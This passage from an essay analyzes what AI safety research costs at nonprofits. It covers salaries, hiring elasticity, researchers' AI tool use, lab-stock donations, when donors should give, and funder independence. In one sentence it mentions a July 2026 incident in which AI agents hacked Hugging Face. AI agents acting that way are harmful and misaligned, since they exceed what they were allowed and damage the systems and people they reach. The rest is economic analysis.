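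With a $227,000 salary and the other Berkeley assumptions, the formula gives only about $469,000. Executive pay, which came to $86,000 per researcher, explains part of the difference. Payments to contractors probably explain more. METR pays contractors to attempt its test tasks so that it can compare their times with an AI's, and it also used contractors to build its infrastructure. It has since hired some of the best of them as full-time staff, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). A charity's tax return does not count contractors' fees as salaries, so a donor who looked only at the wage bill would miss them.

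Other nonprofits cost much less per person. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* gives a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for 12.93 full-time-equivalent staff. Apart Research, which runs AI safety research events and fellowships, sought $954,800 for 2025 to support eight full-time staff, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — Annual Budget*.

| Nonprofit | Spending or budget | People counted | Cost per person |
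|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2024 | $8.23 million | About 13 researchers (estimate) | $631,000 |
| Forethought, 2026 | $4.1 million | 12.93 staff of all kinds | $317,000 |
| Apart Research, 2025 | $0.95 million | 8 staff of all kinds | $119,000 |

Some of this spread comes from the way the table counts people. If ten of Forethought's staff were researchers, each researcher-year would cost $410,000. The organizations also do different kinds of work. Forethought's writing on questions such as how to prevent coups that use AI takes little computing. Apart budgeted only $86,400 per staff member for pay and benefits, and participants who are not on its payroll do much of the research at its events.

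Dividing a grant by a headcount is riskier, because a grant can cover any number of years. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant. If Redwood had 20 researchers, the grant would come to $900,000 per researcher-year over two years but $450,000 over four.

### Why growth costs more than the average

Forethought also drew up a larger 2026 budget, with $5.1 million for 16.02 staff. The additional 3.09 people would cost about $324,000 each, barely more than the average of $317,000. Forethought could expect to grow this cheaply because it already had strong applicants and thought it might not have enough money to hire all those it wanted.

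METR cannot find enough qualified people at its current pay. A nonprofit in that position may have to raise pay to grow. If the whole staff gets the raise, the next hire costs much more than her own salary.

Suppose a nonprofit employs 100 researchers at $350,000 each and the supply elasticity is 2. Hiring one more person increases the staff by 1%, so pay has to rise by 0.5%, or $1,750. The existing researchers then cost $175,000 more in total. With the new researcher's $350,000, the nonprofit spends an extra $525,000 to gain one person.

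The general formula follows from the wage bill, which is w × N for N researchers who each earn w. If hiring one more person raises everyone's pay by dw/dN, the wage bill grows by

w + N × dw/dN = w(1 + 1/e)

where e is the supply elasticity. The table applies this to a salary of $350,000.

| Supply elasticity | Raise needed for 1% more staff | Salary cost of one more researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | $420,000 |
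| 2 | 0.5% | $525,000 |
| 1 | 1% | $700,000 |
| 0.5 | 2% | $1,050,000 |

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi estimated an elasticity of about 2 in their experiment with government jobs in Mexico. Nobody seems to have measured it for AI safety researchers, and it probably depends on who is hiring. One nonprofit can attract people from other nonprofits, so it may face an elasticity of 2 even if the elasticity for the whole field is only 0.5. The nonprofit would then report that each new researcher cost $525,000, while a donor who wanted the whole field to grow should expect to pay twice that.

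Larger raises work the same way. Suppose a nonprofit has 35 staff, all earning $350,000, and has to raise everyone's pay to $450,000 to attract five more. Its annual wage bill rises from $12.25 million to $18 million, an increase of $5.75 million, or $1.15 million per new hire. The five new hires receive only $2.25 million of that increase, and the other $3.5 million goes to existing staff.

The newcomers also need benefits, computing, managers and desks. At the Berkeley rates, these cost about $280,000 per person, which brings the full cost of adding each one to about $1.43 million a year. That is more than twice the average full cost of $670,000 in Ruth's case, even though no one earns more than $450,000.

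The $3.5 million raise may also persuade some existing staff to stay. If four of the 35 would otherwise have left for labs that year, the nonprofit has in effect gained nine people, and the salary cost per person falls to about $640,000. A director should therefore look at recent resignations as well as failed searches before deciding that a general raise is too expensive.

### Paying only new hires more

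The nonprofit could instead pay the five newcomers $450,000 each and leave everyone else at $350,000. Each newcomer would then add less than half as much to salary costs as with a general raise. But the existing staff would soon find out, since job postings in California have to show pay ranges, and they might resent earning $100,000 less for the same work.

In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas, Moretti and colleagues (2012) tested how people react to such news by telling a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' pay. Those who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied and more likely to say they would look for another job, while those who earned more were no happier than before.

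The effect of a pay gap on staff also depends on whether they can see the reason for it. For *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018), Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani hired Indian factory workers in small teams and paid some team members more than others. Workers paid less than their teammates produced less and came to work less often, unless they could easily see that the better-paid teammates produced more. Research output is hard to measure, so a safety nonprofit may struggle to convince its staff that a newcomer deserves $100,000 more.

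Each resignation costs the nonprofit $100,000 a year in higher salary for a replacement, plus $60,000 for recruitment. If the replacement needs six months to learn the work, the nonprofit also loses half a researcher-year, worth about $335,000 at Ruth's full cost, which brings the first-year total to roughly $495,000. Seven resignations, a fifth of the original staff, would cost almost as much as the $3.5 million the nonprofit saved.

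| Policy | Added cost in the first year | Cost per person gained |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets $450,000 | $5.75 million | $1.15 million |
| New hires get $450,000, existing staff $400,000 | $4 million | $800,000 |
| Only new hires get $450,000, nobody leaves | $2.25 million | $450,000 |
| Only new hires get $450,000, seven people leave | $5.7 million | $1.14 million |

Seven extra resignations in one year would be a lot, so paying only new hires more will usually be cheaper at first. The saving is likely to shrink as the original staff leave and the nonprofit replaces them at the higher salary. A partial raise for existing staff may be the safest choice if several of them could easily get lab offers.

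### How much AI a researcher uses

The $26,000 for AI tools in Ruth's budget is far less than what researchers use at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 230 working days, that comes to $552,000, which is more than the top of METR's advertised salary range and about nine times the postdoc's salary. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some of the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, which would be $5.3 million a year.

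Few people had used AI on this scale even a few months earlier. The investor Tunguz read the median from an OpenAI chart as $14 a day in late March. OpenAI put it at just over $600 in mid-August, in a September post with the same main title as the November one. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about once a month. With use growing that fast, $552,000 is a poor forecast for 2027 and well above what the median researcher used over 2026 as a whole.

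OpenAI's cost is lower than these figures because it runs its own models and doesn't pay itself list prices. But if it is short of computing power, each dollar of AI its researchers use may be a dollar of lost sales. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including project managers and people who build infrastructure.

A nonprofit may also pay much less than list price. The developer whose use was worth $2,180 paid only $200 for two monthly subscriptions. But such plans limit usage, so Ruth could not get $2,400 of AI a day for the price of a subscription, and large companies generally pay list prices.

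METR and some other nonprofits get free AI tools from the labs, so their accounts understate what their research costs. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists a March 2026 donation from OpenAI of access to ChatGPT and its coding agent, worth an estimated $120,000. That would pay the median OpenAI researcher for 50 days. A budget should still include free tools at the price the nonprofit would pay if the donations stopped.

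Donors have begun to pay for computing separately. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing alone, according to Epoch AI's *Funders* page. The grant is for a whole organization, but it is only slightly more than the cost of the computing that the median OpenAI researcher would use in a year.

### Whether AI tools replace researchers

AI agents can already do a large part of a researcher's work, but their success varies by type of task. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Over the six months before OpenAI's September post, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks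 that agents completed successfully.

In mid-August, agents at OpenAI ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that a person worked. Those hours can include time spent on bad ideas. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

How agents change a researcher's value depends on which part of her work they take over. Suppose Ruth spends 40% of her time choosing questions and judging results, and 60% writing code and running experiments. If agents did all the coding and experiments, she could complete 2.5 times as many projects. At OpenAI's median level of AI use, her full cost would rise from $670,000 to about $1.2 million, but the cost of what she used to produce in a year would fall to about $480,000. If agents did only half of the coding and experiments,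 she would complete 1.4 times as many projects, and the same amount of research would cost about $840,000, more than before. At this level of spending, the tools pay for themselves only if they raise her output by at least 79%.

A nonprofit doesn't have to spend that much. The first few thousand dollars spent on AI probably save a researcher more time than the last few thousand, so a director could raise the budget in steps and stop when an increase no longer helps researchers finish noticeably more work.

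AI tools can make each researcher more valuable and still reduce the number of jobs a fixed budget can fund. A nonprofit with $6.7 million could employ ten people at Ruth's original cost, or between five and six at OpenAI's level of AI use. If the tools made each of them 2.5 times as productive, the smaller team would produce 40% more research than the team of ten. If donors responded by giving more, the nonprofit would also want to hire more people.

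The case for buying AI is stronger at a nonprofit that is short of people. When each additional researcher costs $1.43 million because everyone gets a raise, spending another $526,000 on AI for an existing researcher is better if it raises her output by more than 37%.

Junior engineers seem to have the most to lose. OpenAI's agents are particularly good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. Attendance has fallen at some teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. But in August, high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. This suggests that a nonprofit may need fewer people to keep experiments running, while researchers who can choose good experiments become more valuable. But researchers have usually learned to choose experiments by running them, so a field that stopped hiring juniors would eventually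 run short of senior researchers.

We also don't know how well OpenAI's results apply to other research. METR (2026) warns that agents may find good solutions to textbook problems in AI research without being able to improve the highly optimized methods that labs use. Safety evaluators have a further problem, because the agents come from the companies they evaluate. If METR asked one OpenAI model to check another's test results, a person would still have to verify that check.

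Using more agents also raises the cost of running experiments. OpenAI expects computing power to limit research more as other obstacles shrink, and a nonprofit has far less of it than OpenAI does. If agents let Ruth design five times as many experiments, she would have to raise her budget for running them from $24,000 to $120,000, or most of her designs would go unused.

Labs also offer researchers generous access to AI. If Ruth, like the median professor, values a dollar of research resources at 10 cents of salary, $552,000 of AI a year would be worth about $55,000 in salary to her. If AI raises researchers' output faster at labs than at nonprofits, labs can afford to offer them even more.

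## Deciding what donors should pay for, and when

When a lab's share price rises, safety nonprofits have to compete with bigger offers, but some of their donors also get richer. Suppose a donor plans to give $10 million in lab shares, enough for about 15 researcher-years at Ruth's full cost of $670,000. If the price doubles, the gift is worth $20 million. A year of Ruth's RSUs is also worth $150,000 more, and matching that in salary would raise her full cost to about $822,000. The gift would then pay for 24 researcher-years. If the price halves instead, the gift is worth $5 million. Employers seldom cut salaries, so Ruth would still cost $670,000 a year, and the gift would pay for only seven researcher-years.

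### Pledges, projections and money received

Anthropic's listing is the main reason safety nonprofits expect more money. Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, and the board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $74 billion on November 23, and Anthropic had not said when it would start giving money away (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). Safety nonprofits may not get much of the money, because Anthropic says most of its own safety research belongs inside the company, and its main example of what the fund could address is AI's effect on jobs.

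About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares to charity. The company adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving staff, and one for each given by newer staff. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees had pledged $23 billion in stock, to which the company would add $53 billion. Many of these employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. They may then put the shares into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing money on to working charities.

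Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts their stakes at roughly 1.69 billion shares. It valued the pledge at $79 billion in October, using the last private share price. At the listing price, the pledge was worth $112 billion. The prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable.

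Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that new giving could reach "$40-ish billion" a year. The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, in which stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI create $370 billion in charitable assets and donors spend 10% of them each year. OpenAI has not listed, and donors may spend more slowly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe."

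| Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Shares committed; no timetable for gifts |
| Employees' pledges and company match | $76 billion at $95 a share | Pledged; mostly locked up until spring 2027 |
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | Voluntary and revocable |
| New giving from AI wealth | About $40 billion a year | Projection |
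| Coefficient Giving's outside donors | Over $200 million in 2025 | Directed to grants, for all causes |
| Redwood Research's grant | $36 million | Awarded in November 2025 |

The outside donors' figure comes from Cari Tuna's conversation with Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, and excludes what she and Dustin Moskovitz gave. Charities have received very little compared with what has been pledged, but the pledges could still transform the field. If 1% of Berger's $40 billion went to safety research, it would pay for about 600 researcher-years annually at Ruth's full cost. Until some of the pledged money arrives, a director should hire only with money in the bank or a signed grant.

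### What another million dollars buys

The next table uses the full costs worked out earlier for Berkeley, London and a university. The cost of training is a rough estimate.

| Use of $1 million | What it buys |
|---|---|
| Higher pay for current staff | A $50,000 raise for about 20 people |
| New posts in Berkeley, with good applicants waiting | 1.5 researcher-years |
| New posts in Berkeley, if everyone needs a raise | 0.7 researcher-years |
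| New posts in London | 2.7 researcher-years |
| University postdocs | 4.5 researcher-years |
| Training | About 17 trainees |
| Computing | $100,000 each for ten researchers |

Raises for 20 people are worth the money if they prevent at least three resignations a year, because replacing a researcher like Ruth costs about $395,000 in recruitment and lost work. If the nonprofit could not replace the people who left, preventing two resignations would be enough. Keeping each of those two researchers would cost about $1.17 million a year, including half the cost of the raises, compared with $1.43 million to attract a newcomer by raising everyone's pay.

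FAR.AI's expansion gives a rough idea of what new research posts cost. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a governance team and support at least 20 fellows annually. Most of the money is a single three-year grant of $28,675,000 from Coefficient Giving, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. That is about $9.6 million a year, or $637,000 for each of 15 new researchers if the grant paid for nothing else. If the fellows, governance team and other expenses took $3 million a year, each new researcher would cost about $437,000.

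Donors can also fund new organizations. Through *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving is looking for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. A new organization could create jobs for junior researchers whom existing nonprofits have no room to supervise. Recruiting its founder from outside the field would avoid taking an employee from a nonprofit such as METR or Redwood.

Hiring in London is better value than hiring in Berkeley if the London researcher is at least 56% as productive as the Berkeley one. The saving may shrink as nonprofits expand in London, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI hire there too. A city without a frontier lab may be cheaper still, though researchers there would have fewer colleagues to learn from. Some funders help with this, such as Foresight Institute, whose *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing in Berlin and San Francisco.

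Training costs less per person, but it is harder to tell how many researchers it adds. For 12 weeks, MATS has offered each fellow a stipend of about $15,000, about $12,000 in computing, and housing and meals. If housing, meals, offices and staff cost another $33,000 per fellow, the total is about $60,000. Ryan Kidd of MATS checked alumni's online profiles in 2025 and found that about 80% of those who had finished before that year were still working on AI safety, while about 10% were working on making AI more capable.

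At those rates, $1 million would train 17 people, of whom 13 or 14 would work on safety. Many of them would have done so anyway, since MATS selects people who already want to. If five would not have done so without the program, each additional researcher cost $200,000 to train, not counting salary. Some will also take safety jobs at labs, and a donor who wants independent research may not count those as successes.

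Spending $100,000 a year on extra computing for a researcher is worthwhile if it makes them at least 15% more productive. But a nonprofit should look for free computing first. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download.

If a nonprofit is turning away strong applicants, a donor should usually pay for new posts. If it cannot find qualified people, as at METR, money for another salary may go unspent and is probably better used for training or computing. Training only helps if somebody has time to supervise the graduates, so a donor might pay for a senior researcher and two trainees together.

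### Whether to give now or next year

A donor can also invest the money and give later. Suppose the donated assets grow by r over a year, the full cost of a researcher-year rises by g, and a researcher-year is worth a fraction d less if it happens a year later. Then each dollar buys (1 + r)/(1 + g) times as many researcher-years after the wait, and each of them is worth 1 − d times as much. Waiting wins only if

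(1 + r)(1 − d) > 1 + g

If r is 20%, g is 25% and d is zero, the left side is 1.20 and the right side is 1.25, so the donor should give now. A gift of $1 million buys 1.49 researcher-years today. In a year it would be $1.2 million, but a researcher-year would cost $837,500, so it would buy only 1.43. Waiting therefore loses 4%, which a donor could reasonably accept if they expect to choose much better grants next year.

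The case for giving now is stronger if earlier work is more valuable. Research on a safeguard is worth little if it is finished after labs have released the models that needed the safeguard. With d at 10%, the left side falls to 1.08, and a donor who waits loses 14% of the gift's value.

But d could also be negative, because better AI tools may let a researcher do more next year than this year. If they raise her output by 30% but the delay makes that output 20% less useful, her work next year would be worth 1.04 times as much as her work this year, so d would be −0.04. The left side would then be 1.248, almost exactly equal to the right.

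When to pay also depends on what the donor is paying for. Trainees need time to become good researchers, so a donor who expects a shortage in 2028 should pay for training well before then. Computing power is easier to postpone, since a nonprofit can buy it when it has an experiment to run.

A 20% return is optimistic, since lab share prices already reflect the growth that investors expect.

### If lab shares crash

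Austin Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) lists questions he wrote for an AI safety strategy summit in October, with comments from about five people. Chen first asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier labs will lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen also asks how much safety funding would disappear with the labs' value. He suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and another large safety funder, have a lot of their wealth tied to AI, as do lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation.

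The table shows what a donor with $1 million in lab shares could buy after waiting a year. The same shares would buy 1.49 researcher-years today.

| Change in share price | Change in full cost | Researcher-years after waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Up 20% | Up 25% | 1.43 |
| Down 50% | Up 25% | 0.60 |
| Down 50% | Down 10% | 0.83 |
| Down 80% | Down 10% | 0.33 |

A crash would make labs' offers less attractive, which should help nonprofits recruit. But for the donor to break even after a 50% fall, the cost of a researcher-year would also have to fall by half. That is unlikely when most of the cost is salaries nonprofits have already agreed to pay.

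One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. If so, a donor might keep lab shares to have the most money when AI is advancing fastest and the danger is greatest, a strategy some effective altruists call mission hedging. It could suit a donor who is willing to give little for several years, but it is risky for a nonprofit that has to pay its staff every month. If a nonprofit got 70% of its $10 million budget from people who held lab shares, and those donors halved their gifts, it would lose $3.5 million a year. It might have to dismiss a third of its researchers, and it could not easily rehire them if AI progress resumed.

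Charities in this field have lost a major funder before. The FTX Future Fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed in November 2022, and some charities never received money they had counted on. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare nonprofit, told Pollard that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But having several donors adds little protection if they all own Anthropic shares.

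A donor can remove much of this risk by selling shares now and paying for several years of research at once. The nonprofit should then keep the money in cash or short-term government bonds. The donor will miss any later gain in the shares, but the researchers will still have their jobs if the shares fall.

### When many donors arrive at once

A single donor hardly affects researchers' pay. But if many donors double their giving in the same year, nonprofits have more money to compete for roughly the same researchers, and much of it may go to higher salaries.

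The supply elasticity, e, determines how much of the extra spending goes to higher pay and how much to more researchers. Salary spending is pay multiplied by the number of researchers, so if spending grows by a factor of k, pay grows by a factor of k^(1/(1+e)) and the number of researchers by a factor of k^(e/(1+e)). The table shows the effect of doubling spending.

| Supply elasticity | Rise in pay | Rise in number of researchers |
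|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% |

Something similar happened in American science, where the economist Austan Goolsbee found that a large part of federal research spending went into higher pay for scientists and engineers. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), he concluded that estimates ignoring this could overstate the benefits of such spending by 30% to 50%.

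Higher pay also attracts new people, though it takes time. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Ryoo and Rosen, 2004) found that American students' decisions to study engineering responded strongly to what engineers could expect to earn. Safety research may grow faster than engineering did, because many machine learning researchers could switch to it after a few months of training. If the elasticity of supply were 0.2 in the first year and 2 after several years, doubling spending would add 12% more researchers at first and 59% eventually. But people will only change careers for higher pay if they expect it to last, so a donor who promises $1 million a year for five years may attract more people than one who gives $5 million for a single year.

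Donors also need grantmakers to distribute new money. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. That would average $17 million to $33 million each. By March 2025, Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, had written that a shortage of technical grantmakers was limiting its safety grants. He was also surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding, so more grantmakers would not have solved the whole problem.

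Funders often hire from the organizations they support. Sharp's *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* describes how funders with new AI wealth and social impact teams at the labs recruit nonprofit staff at far higher pay than the nonprofits could afford. If a safety funder hired Redwood's best research manager to choose grants, Redwood could end up with more money but be less able to use it.

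Pressure to spend quickly can also lead to bad grants. Young (2026) worries in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that the field is returning to the freewheeling regranting of 2022. A funder can limit the damage by starting with one year of support and agreeing in advance on what would justify more, though this makes it harder for a nonprofit to offer permanent jobs.

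### When lab wealth pays for scrutiny of labs

Stan writes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations," meaning that its funding depends on what the labs are worth. There may be less money to examine the labs if their shares fall, and funders may not want to support work that could lower the share price while it is rising.

Giving up personal profit does not fully solve the second problem. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it. But if a foundation held $1 billion in Anthropic shares and funded a report that cut the share price by 5%, it would lose $50 million that it could have spent on malaria or AI safety, so even an unselfish funder would have a reason to hope the report was mild.

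Anthropic's donation match strengthens the company's ties to the charities that receive it. When a longer-serving employee gives a charity $1 million in shares, Anthropic gives it another $3 million. An evaluator that refuses money from labs has to refuse the match, however independent-minded the employee is.

Berger argues that the alternatives to philanthropy are worse. He told Smith that governments move too slowly to build safeguards for AI and that companies should not regulate themselves. Government safety institutes have also struggled to keep their staff. Berger said Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy. OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyze a July 2026 incident in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Berger also rejected the idea that his organization is the "Anthropic Foundation."

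He is right that somebody has to pay for this work, and so far few people without ties to the AI industry have offered to. That is a reason to accept the money with safeguards, but it doesn't show that the money has no influence. Better evidence of independence would be a record of Coefficient Giving's grantees publishing findings that hurt Anthropic and then having their grants renewed.

FAR.AI says its range of funders protects its independence, but the grant from Coefficient Giving makes up as much as 95% of the "over $30 million" it announced. Another supporter, the AI Safety Fund, has the backing of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that several of the labs founded. A nonprofit that wants to be independent should therefore check how much of its budget it would lose if its largest funder left, and whether its other funders depend on the same companies.

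Grant terms can also help. A funder can pay for three years in advance and give up any right to see findings before publication. The evaluator would still know who might renew the grant, but it could publish a damaging report in the first year and have two years to find other funding.

### What a small donor can do

A gift of $5,000 pays for less than two days of Ruth's work at full cost. It can still matter, particularly to a small nonprofit or one that refuses money from lab employees.

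Before giving, a donor can ask the nonprofit what its next hire would cost in total and what it would do if it raised nothing more. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a good answer from Balsa Research, a small policy nonprofit working on US shipping law. Balsa needs $250,000 to continue much as it is and hire an editor, and could make good use of up to $650,000. An extra analyst would cost about $150,000. AI researchers cost much more, but a safety nonprofit could publish the same kind of list.

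The donor should also check who already funds the group, for example in *Trace*, Manifund's free database of AI safety grants. If a large funder plans to cover whatever a nonprofit cannot raise elsewhere, a $5,000 gift may just save that funder $5,000. A gift adds more at a nonprofit that large funders have turned down for reasons the donor disagrees with, or at one that limits how much it takes from any single source.

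Lightcone Commons, a platform from the nonprofit behind LessWrong, lets donors who lack the time to study nonprofits rely on grant evaluators and split the cost of projects with other funders. Donors do not have to commit money in advance, and they can read about the first round of grants before joining.

Most small donors should give now. If their savings earn 7% a year while the cost of research rises by 25%, waiting a year reduces the amount of research they can fund by 14%. Even if costs rose by only 5%, giving now would be better if a year's delay made the work more than about 2% less valuable. The main reason to wait is to learn more about where to give.

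A regular gift is also more useful to a director than an occasional one of the same average size, because a salary is a yearly cost. If 134 people each promised $5,000 a year, they could pay Ruth's full cost without relying on anyone's lab shares.
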